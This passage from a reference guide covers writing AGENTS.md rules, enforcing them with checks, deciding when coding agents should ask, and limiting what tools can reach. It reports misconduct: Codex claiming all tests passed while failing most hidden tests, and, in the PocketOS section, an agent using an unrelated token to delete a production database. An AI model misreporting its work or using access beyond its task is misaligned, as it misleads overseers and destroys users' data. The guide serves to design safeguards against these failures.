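Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md contains the line "Always run migrations", which are scripts that change the database schema, but the developer has told the agent not to change the schema. Whether the two instructions conflict depends on what whoever wrote the line meant.

Perhaps the author meant that anyone who changes the data model must also write and run the matching migration. The line would then apply only after a schema change. The developer has ruled out schema changes, so there is no migration to run and the agent can obey both instructions.

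But the author may have meant that people should apply any migrations their colleagues have added before running the tests. One of those could add a column to the orders table. If the test suite creates a temporary database and deletes it afterwards, the developer probably won't mind. If other people use the database, the migration is what she forbade. In that case, the agent should leave the database alone and mention in its plan that a migration is waiting.

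Neither reading lets the agent alter the schema for pagination. The line describes a routine, which does not override a specific ban from the user. The maintainers could have avoided the ambiguity with a longer line: "After changing a model, write a migration and run it on your local database, so that the tests use the current tables. If the user has ruled out schema changes, do neither, and tell them what the migration would have done."

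Agents resolve such conflicts differently. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found this by accident after giving four coding agents a 278-word rules file and some small programming tasks. One rule asked for idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, say, charging a customer twice. Another rule told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for keys. Three agents followed the task. Codex followed the rule about keys, and it scored 67.7% on hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete with all tests passing. The tests it had added did pass, but in each of those steps its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

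The result suggests that a builder can't tell from the wording of two conflicting rules which one an agent will follow. It doesn't show that Codex wrote worse code, because Dhuri designed the hidden tests to favor code that followed the task, and a team that wanted the keys might have preferred Codex's version. Each combination also ran only once.

### Success rates and costs

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether project instruction files help agents complete tasks. No existing benchmark included repositories with developer-written instruction files, so the researchers built CtxBench, a set of 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. An LLM agent wrote a precise description of each task and tests for it, and the researchers reviewed both by hand. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real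 GitHub issues.

Four agent-model pairs attempted each task once without a file and once with a file generated by a coding agent. On CtxBench, they also attempted each task with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of CtxBench tasks on which all tests passed.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
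| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average by about half a percentage point, which was also not significant.

Developers' files beat generated ones (p = 0.038). The study's introduction gives the advantage as 7%, whereas the averages in the table differ by 4.2 percentage points. The 7% is probably a relative difference, since 4.2 is about 7% of 57.8. The evidence is modest because this is one of four comparisons, and the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

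The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. Developers' files raised it by an average of about 19%, calculated from the reported costs. With a file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more of the repository. They also used the tools that the file named. For example, they used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

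Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps, probably because agents could find the same information elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation from the repositories, generated instruction files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average.

Khatri also found no detectable effect on success, in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point difference 43% of the time. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agent had usually made a design or logic mistake that no fact in the project file would have corrected.

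Lulla and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect on cost when they ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64% and the median number of output tokens (the units in which a model writes text) by 16.58%, while the median total number of tokens barely changed. They checked 50 outputs for obvious failures but did not otherwise test whether the code was correct.

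Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies disagree partly because they used different families of agents. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex as well as Claude Code. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, and files that described both the project's structure and conventions, which may have saved Codex some searching. Nobody has run both sets of tasks under the same conditions, so a team can't assume that its own file will raise or lower the agent's cost.

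*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) instead varied the file's content, testing all 31 combinations of five kinds, such as function descriptions and testing advice. Agents had to rebuild five very simple Python libraries from the file alone. Of the libraries rebuilt with GPT-5.4, 12.99% passed all the original tests, while none rebuilt with the smaller Gemma 4 did. Including every kind of content did not reliably improve the code, and the most useful kind differed between the two models. Since an agent doing ordinary maintenance also has the existing code to work from, these results are weak evidence of which content would help it.

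### Obeying a rule without passing more tests

A project file can change how an agent works without changing whether its code passes the tests. In one repository Khatri studied, the AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt on average without the file and 2.44 times with it. Khatri calls this finding exploratory, and it comes from only a few tasks. Still, a maintainer who wrote that warning would welcome fewer full runs even if the success rate stayed the same.

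Most rules serve purposes that tests don't check. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 85.4% of repositories with instruction files have rules about workflow, 79.3% have rules about the agent's own behaviour, and 88.7% have rules about the code itself. Many of the rules about code won't affect a test either. If the shop's instruction file requires the shared pagination component, a home-made one may work just as well and still annoy whoever maintains it.

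CtxBench was unlikely to detect such benefits. Gloaguen and colleagues asked for tests that any working solution would pass, so a patch could break the project's conventions and still succeed. Their task descriptions were also precise, whereas real users leave things out and rely on the project file to supply them. The experiment is good evidence against adding a file in the hope of solving more tasks, but it does not measure how well a file conveys what its authors want.

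That depends on whether agents obey the rules, and the evidence is mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions well, but they base this mainly on the use of named tools, which is an easy kind of instruction to obey. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real project files against the commits agents made while those files were in place. Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

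These percentages are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, so "always" and "never" often describe only a few cases. A language model wrote the scripts that checked compliance, and only 71.3% of the 94 scripts that one researcher inspected tested the instruction correctly. Some were too strict and others too lenient. The study also has no comparison without the files, so it can't show how often agents complied only because the existing code already followed the same convention. Still, an author should not assume that an agent will obey a rule just because the rule is clear and in the file.

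### Deciding what to write

Each line of a system prompt or instruction file costs money and competes with the others for the model's attention, so it should give information the agent couldn't find by itself. It also shouldn't contradict another line. Bousetouane, whose company makes the tool used for the measurements, reports that agents follow instructions better when those instructions are consistent. Each line should also make clear when and where it applies, and preferably why. The reason helps in cases the writer didn't foresee, such as whether a ban on schema changes covers adding an index.

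Here is how this might work on a draft of the shop's AGENTS.md.

| Draft line | Decision |
|---|---|
| "The pages are in /web and the server code is in /api." | Delete it. The agent can see this by listing the folders. |
| "Write clean, maintainable code." | Delete it. It doesn't specify anything the agent should do differently. |
| "Always run migrations." | Rewrite it with a scope and a reason, as above. |
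| "Use the shared pagination component." | Keep it, and add "on new list pages, so that keyboard navigation works everywhere". |
| "The reporting team's queries read the orders table directly." | Keep it. Nothing in the repository reveals this. |
| "Ask before every change." and "Work independently." | Choose one, or state which kinds of change each applies to. |

An instruction should also go in the source that matches its scope. The system prompt applies to every project and every user of the product, so a project-specific instruction like "use the shared pagination component" does not belong there. The developer's ban on schema changes applies only to this task. If someone copied it into AGENTS.md, it would obstruct the next person who needs a new column.

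The final step is to test each rule by running the agent with and without it. The author picks a few tasks where the rule ought to change the agent's behaviour and a few where it shouldn't, and runs each task several times both ways. The author should score obedience to the rule separately from test results and cost. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point change in success rates would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks, but a rule's direct effect can be much easier to detect, as the figures for uv show. If the agent behaves the same without the rule, the author can usually delete it, unless it warns about something rare and serious that didn't come up in the test tasks.

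Anthropic's experience shows why tests should cover more than the behaviour that a line targets. The company wanted Claude Code to produce less text with its new model, Opus 4.7, so it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing revealed no problem, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026.

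According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line combined with other changes to the prompt to make the agent's code worse. Anthropic found this while investigating users' complaints, by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Two faults unrelated to the system prompt had also caused complaints in the preceding weeks, which made the causes harder to separate. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Its account concerns coding quality, but a limit on the final message could also leave the agent less room to report what it hadn't done.

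### Turning a rule into a check

A written rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, because the rule is only one part of the context the model uses to choose its next action. The model may misread the rule or give more weight to the task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

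DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that when it used the coding agent Cline, the agent skipped steps of its own plans and did not follow written conventions, and that adding more rule files did not help. The group recommends "propose, extract, enforce", in which the agent proposes a plan, the system extracts the rules relevant to it, and those rules are then enforced. It offers no measurements, and some of its remedies are weaker than "enforce" suggests. For coding conventions, it puts the relevant rules at the top of the prompt, where the model can still fail to follow them.

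*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works alongside an existing coding agent and attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. The user can mark a rule as strict, which requires the agent to submit evidence that it complied, or as testable, which also requires it to run a test. If the agent tries to mark a step as complete without the evidence, Zoro's command returns an error that names the rule that lacks evidence, which also reminds the agent of the rule when it needs it.

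The researchers tried this on nine substantial tasks, using Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the rules were only stored in AGENTS.md, the agent followed 51% of them. Attaching them to the plan raised this to 68%, and requiring evidence raised it to 80%. Compliance with process rules, such as running a migration after a schema change, rose the most, from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. The share of requested features that worked did not change significantly, which again shows that compliance can improve without task success improving.

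Each task ran once per condition, in two applications that the researchers had built and written the rules for, so the gains may be smaller in other projects. The full system used about four times as many tokens. Zoro controls the agent's record of its progress but not its edits, and the agent supplies the evidence itself, so it could in principle submit a poor test. Ma and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to ambiguous rules that the agent followed literally. In a separate study with 12 users, participants refined 13 rules that the agent had misapplied in a first task, and the agent applied 12 of them correctly in the second.

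Ordinary code can often check important rules without relying on the agent's evidence. The following table, which is original to this reference, applies this idea to the shop.

| Written rule | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Don't change the schema | Refuse migration commands and edits to the migrations folder | A script that alters the tables by another route |
| Run the linter (a program that finds style errors) before finishing | Don't let the agent finish until the linter has run after the last edit and reported no errors | Problems the linter isn't set up to find |
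| Use the shared pagination component | Flag any new list page that doesn't import it | A page that imports the component but doesn't use it |
| Keep explanations short but complete | None that is reliable; a person has to judge | |

The scaffolding can record whether the agent followed an instruction such as "run the linter", because it carries out the agent's commands. Voria and colleagues studied finished commits and had to leave out such instructions, because the resulting files don't show whether the agent followed them.

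Generating checks automatically is difficult. Voria and colleagues obtained scripts for 62.9% of the instructions that they judged checkable from the files, and the 71.3% accuracy they found applies only to those scripts. The most common error was treating an example in the instruction as the rule itself. For instance, a script for "use descriptive names, such as `order_total`" might reject every name except `order_total`. A developer should therefore test a new check on a few changes that obey the rule and a few that break it before letting it block anything.

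A check also has to allow for exceptions. When the developer writes "Fine, add an index if you need one", her message reaches the model but doesn't change the code that refuses migration commands. Unless she or the scaffolding can lift the block for that one migration, the agent will have her permission but be unable to act on it.

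## Deciding when the agent should ask and when it should act

Instructions and checks cover only what somebody thought to write down. The developer of the orders page hasn't said how people should move from one page to the next, and the shop's AGENTS.md may not say either. If it doesn't, the agent has to choose for her or ask. In real sessions agents seldom ask, although Tang and colleagues traced 44% of misread requests to underspecified instructions.

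### Comparing the two costs

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat the choice between asking and acting as a decision theory problem in which the agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. They tested this on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, but not on coding. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which the agent asks if and only if the net value of asking is greater than the value of acting at once.

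The simplified version below is this reference's own. It needs four estimates:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.
- *q* is the chance that the user's answer settles the matter.
- *R* is the cost of redoing the work after a wrong guess.
- *I* is the cost of interrupting the user.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is *p* × *R*. If it asks, the user pays *I* for certain, and the agent may still guess wrong when the answer doesn't help, so the expected cost is *I* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *R*. Asking is cheaper when

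*p* × *q* × *R* > *I*.

Suppose the agent plans to add numbered pages but estimates a 30% chance that the developer wants more orders to load as she scrolls. There is an 80% chance that her answer would settle which one she wants, and switching later would take her 40 minutes of explaining, reviewing and testing. The left side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 minutes. If answering the question would take her 3 minutes, including the time to get back to her own work, the agent should ask.

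For the number of orders per page, the agent estimates a 10% chance that 25 is wrong, and changing it later would take 2 minutes. That gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 minutes, so the agent should pick 25 and continue without asking.

All these numbers are invented, and a real agent's estimates will be rough, but rough estimates are often good enough. In the first case, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 9%, so it would still be right to ask if the agent's estimate were three times too high. In the second, no estimate of *p* could justify a question, because the interruption is worse than redoing the work.

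The formula assumes that the developer notices a wrong guess soon after the agent makes it. If the error could reach customers first, *R* must include the harm to them. The formula also applies only to choices she left open. She banned schema changes, so the agent may not add a column to the orders table without her permission, even if asking would take too long.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

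For an irreversible action, *R* is the size of the loss. Suppose the developer later says "delete the old test orders", and two tables fit the description. The agent is 98% sure which one she means. If repairing a wrong deletion would take two working days, or 960 minutes, the result is 0.02 × 0.8 × 960 = 15.4 minutes, so the agent should ask even though it is nearly certain.

If nobody could recover the data, the decision would depend on whether a probability was 1% or 0.1%, which no model can estimate reliably. The scaffolding should require confirmation in such cases, whatever the model's estimate. It can also make the action reversible by copying the table first. If restoring the table then takes 5 minutes, the sum falls to 0.08 minutes.

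Models do not seem to make this adjustment on their own. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They worded each in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how far a mistake would spread. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or production system and could not be undone.

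The precision of the target made a much larger difference. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs where the instruction named a unique target, but in only 8.6% where the reference was vaguest. The agents ran without confirmation prompts and used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Stronger models may be more careful, but a builder shouldn't count on it. The scaffolding can keep its own list of commands that destroy data or touch production, and treat *R* as high for all of them.

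### Whether agents notice that they are guessing

The rule fails if the model fills a gap without noticing it, because its own estimate of *p* is then close to zero. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested for this with 500 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had already judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o shortened each issue, keeping its technical terms but dropping much of the detail. Agents then worked from the full issue, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user to question. GPT-4o also played the user, who had the full issue and answered only from it.

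The study measured how well agents detect missing information, ask questions that obtain it, and use the answers to solve the task. When the prompt required agents to ask, all six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues than they did without a user, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had on full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

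The agents were much worse at detecting that information was missing. In a separate test, each agent received either a full or a shortened issue and could decide whether to ask questions. Agents were told either that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that questions were critical to success (the strong prompt). An agent that decided at random would be right half the time.

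| Model | Right decisions, neutral prompt | Right decisions, strong prompt | Asked about a full issue, strong prompt | Failed to ask about a short issue, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
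| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The same encouragement helped the Claude models, made Deepseek-v2 worse and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked. Llama asked almost every time, even when it didn't need to. Builders tuning such a prompt should count both needless questions and missed ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify, also found that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask.

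These models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The test may also have been too easy. Naturally vague issues contain more code snippets and error messages than the versions GPT-4o wrote, which may make it harder to spot what they leave out.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tested newer models on 300 tasks, half of them software engineering and half database queries. Each task had three to five gaps or contradictions, many of which emerged only during the work, and the agent had a tool for asking a simulated person about them. On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 23.5% to 36.2% of the gaps. They completed 67% to 85% of these tasks when they had all the information at the start, and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it. The benchmark exaggerates this drop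 because an agent could pass only by resolving every gap. Still, agents that miss about two-thirds of the gaps are clearly poor judges of *p*.

Models fail to ask partly because of how they are trained. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClarifyCoder* that models usually learn from complete programming tasks paired with solutions, which teaches them to write code even when a request is unclear or incomplete. Adding training examples where the right response was a question raised the rate of asking by 40 percentage points and the rate of good questions by 30.

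Most builders can't retrain the model, but they can use the scaffolding to detect when it is guessing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the model score, before each step, how much it would be guessing on the user's behalf, and requires it to ask if the score is above a set threshold. This still relies on the model's assessment of itself. Another approach is to generate several candidate programs and ask wherever they behave differently, but according to *CONTRA* (2026), this produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* also generates possible questions but keeps only those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. In tests on agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5, it balanced missed and unnecessary questions better than the methods it was compared with.

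### Which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing details do the most harm. They sorted the information in GitHub issues into six kinds, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions, and had GPT-5 rewrite issues to leave out some kinds. On 700 of the rewritten issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

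To divide the effect among the six kinds of information, they used Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. The Shapley value of error information is the change in the predicted chance of success when it is added to an issue, averaged over every possible order of adding the six kinds one at a time. The average size of the Shapley values was 0.183 for error information, 0.098 for implementation details and 0.057 for expected behaviour.

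The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is only a trend. It also comes from issues that are mostly about bugs. The developer's pagination request involves no error message, so how she expects the page to behave probably matters more. The study also claims that people tend to omit the less useful details, but its table and text are inconsistent about whether 65% of vague issues lack error information or expected behaviour.

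The user also has to be able to answer the question. The study counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see, copy or run, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls leading to an error) or a Python version, while unanswerable ones were about internals, such as the order in which middleware executes. As agents asked more questions, the answerable share fell and success levelled off.

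The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for the agent. Training rewarded questions that were answerable, aimed at high-value information, and neither repetitive nor already answered in the issue. The results on 250 shortened issues were as follows.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
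| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so their results are effectively equal. CLARITI's main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions.

How the agent groups its questions also matters. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three unclear versions of each of 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents and models then questioned a user who followed a fixed script. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.49 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and took 2.40 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put related questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type and then ask about the sort order two turns later.

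The average number of turns can be misleading because it leaves out requirements that the agent never recovered. Aider, running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but recovered 39.6% of the requirements. Codex, listed with the same model, recovered 74.8%. The difference may come from the scaffolding, but the study didn't test this.

*ClarEval* also reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 89.02% of the problems after clarification and 8.94% without it. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary coding, where an agent can often find a missing detail in the repository.

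Grouping questions can also make an interruption worthwhile. Suppose three open choices each add 1.5 minutes to the left side of the formula. None justifies a 3-minute interruption alone, but together they add 4.5 minutes and may justify one message. In an incomplete task about bank transactions in *AM-Bench* (2026), the agent asked in a single message which company to look for, where to write the results and in what format.

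### Asking before the work or during it

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for new software and could inspect the files supplied and question a simulated client for as long as it chose. It then had to write the software without further contact. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the acceptance tests on 67% of tasks, and the weakest did so on 39%.

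Two of the cheaper models also attempted the tasks under other conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks they passed.

| Access to the client's requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6 | 5 |
| Questions at any time during coding | 26 | 13 |
| Questions only before coding | 49 | 39 |
| All requirements supplied at the start | 75 | 71 |

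Questions helped under both arrangements, but much more when the agent finished asking before it started to code. The researchers suggest that agents that learn new requirements midway may confuse them with earlier assumptions. That explanation is untested, and stronger models may cope better. Asking early also fits the real conversations behind the tasks, where an average of 69.2% of the requirements that clients added after their first request came up in the first quarter.

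Agents still stopped asking too soon. When the agent ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The prompt had told agents to clarify, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

Agents can also ask too early. In an extra test on the database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. An agent can account for both results by reading first, then asking, then editing. The control loop can enforce that order by offering only reading and searching tools until the agent has finished asking. If the agent finds a new gap later, it should still be able to ask, and the scaffolding should add the answer to the list of current requirements.

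### What the scaffolding can offer

A question is only one way to let the user correct a guess. The comparison below is this reference's own.

| Option | What the user does | Must the agent notice the gap? | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clarification phase | Answers a group of questions before any editing | Yes | Large tasks with many open choices |
| Question tool | Answers whenever the agent asks | Yes | Gaps that appear during the work |
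| Plan shown before the work | Reads the plan and corrects it | Not always | Design choices that are costly to reverse |
| Stated assumptions | Reads them with the result and objects if necessary | Yes | Cheap choices, or work done while the user is away |
| Small reversible steps | Looks at an early result and changes course | No | Choices that are easier to judge on screen |

An agent needs a way to decide when to start a clarification phase. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), a classifier labels each request as clear or unclear, and a second model writes questions for the unclear ones. This takes little compute, but a classifier that is given only the request will miss gaps that appear in the code.

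Giving agents a question tool may make them more likely to ask. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding agent. They suspect the difference arises because Codex has an explicit way to ask, but they didn't test this by adding one to OpenCode. A tool isn't enough on its own, since the agents in *HiL-Bench* had one and still missed most of the gaps.

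A developer can spot a guess in the agent's plan that the agent didn't recognise as one. If the plan is to "load 25 more orders whenever the user reaches the bottom", she can object even though the agent saw no reason to ask. This works only if she reads the plan and it describes what she will see on the page, which "implement pagination" does not.

Stating an assumption takes the least effort from the user. The agent might write, "I kept the search filter on when you change pages. Tell me if you'd rather it cleared." *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to vague requests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing the vagueness. The same categories would work for reviewing a coding agent's logs. The third category deserves the most attention, because the user gets no warning that the agent made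 a choice for her.

Small steps work by lowering *R*. If the agent first builds a rough version of the numbered pages and shows it to the developer, a wrong guess might waste 10 minutes of her time instead of 40. The product is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 minutes, less than the 3-minute interruption, so the agent can go ahead without asking.

### The case against asking

The most obvious objection is that questions interrupt people. A developer may hand work to an agent so that she can do something else, and an agent that waits overnight for an answer wastes the night. The benchmarks understate this problem because their simulated users reply at once and never lose patience. The rule accounts for interruptions through *I*, which the scaffolding can raise when the user is away. The agent can then do the parts that don't depend on her answer, choose the option that is easiest to reverse and leave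 its questions for the morning. Correcting a wrong guess may also take her longer than answering would have.

Users also can't answer every question. If an agent asks a developer whether she wants offset or keyset pagination, two ways of fetching one page of rows from a database, she may not know or care. Such questions can cancel most of the benefit of asking. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed the reward for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, its success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% without any questions. The agent should instead ask about the effect on the user, such as "Do staff need to jump straight to page 40, or only to the next and previous pages?" Of the two techniques, only offset pagination handles jumps easily, so the agent can choose based on her reply.

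Finally, the answer may already be in the code. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per issue, including some about details it could have found in the repository. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and obtained nearly as much information with about four. The agent should search before asking, but this doesn't always reduce *p* to zero, because existing code shows what the project did before, which may not be what the user wants now. If every other list in the shop's back office has numbered pages, the chance that the developer wants something else might fall from 30% to 5%. The calculation then gives 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 minutes, so the agent should follow the convention and mention the choice in its plan.

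## Designing tools and limiting what they can reach

An agent can know exactly what the developer wants and still do the wrong thing because it misunderstands what a tool does. The model normally sees the tool's name, description and list of arguments, along with the text returned by each call, all passed to it by the scaffolding, but not the tool's code.

Suppose the shop's agent has a tool called `reset_database`, with the description "Restores a clean state before tests" and no arguments. Old test orders are making the new pagination tests fail, so the agent calls the tool, which is reasonable given what it knows. But the tool resets whichever database the project's settings point to, and last week someone pointed them at one the whole team shares, so several people lose their work.

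A builder could address this in any part of the tool that the model sees. The tool's name could be `reset_test_database`, and its description could warn that it deletes every row. The tool could require the agent to name the database as an argument, and refuse any that isn't disposable. It could return "Deleted 41,200 orders from shop_shared" instead of "Done", which wouldn't prevent the loss but would reveal it at once. Only the refusal would prevent the loss even if the model misread the description.

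The idea of designing an interface specifically for a model goes back to SWE-agent, a coding agent that Yang and colleagues presented in 2024. They wrote custom shell commands for the model to work with a repository, and called the result an agent-computer interface. Rombaut credits them with showing that the design of these commands affects how well the agent performs. Output made for people can be unsuitable for a model. If a search prints 4,000 matching lines, a person can scroll past most of them, but they may fill a model's context window. A search tool for a model could instead return the number of matches and the ten most relevant files.

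Builders also have to choose between many specialised tools and one general shell. Scaffolding can easily check the arguments of an `edit_file` tool against the developer's rules. A shell command, however, can do anything the account running it is allowed to do, and no description of the shell can cover every possibility.

Error messages need the same care, because the model often chooses its next action from them. If the message is only "Error 403", the model has to guess what to do. A better message is "This token can't open the staging database. Nothing has changed. Ask the user for a staging token", which gives the model a safe next step. Prisma's database software used to respond to a mismatch between a database and its migrations by offering to reset the database, which would delete all its data. Typing "y" was enough to accept. Version 6.5 removed this offer, and version 6.15 blocks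 the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human consents.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one holding customers' live data. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account:

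1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
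4. The token also allowed its holder to delete volumes, which Crane says he didn't know.
5. The agent sent a single delete request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which was gone in nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared too. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

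Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The details of the task, the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose come from Crane's account alone.

Accounts of the PocketOS incident differ on several points. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. That description and the one that places the agent in staging may both be fair, since the task was in staging but the token gave access to production.

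Crane also claims that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. This token had account-wide access, the broadest level, although Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. But a narrower token might not have been enough, because these tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where the holder can act but not which operations are allowed there. A token created for managing domains in the production environment could presumably still have been used to delete that environment's volumes.

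The accounts differ most on the backups. Crane thought they were gone, but according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but its article follows Crane's first account and does not mention the later recovery.

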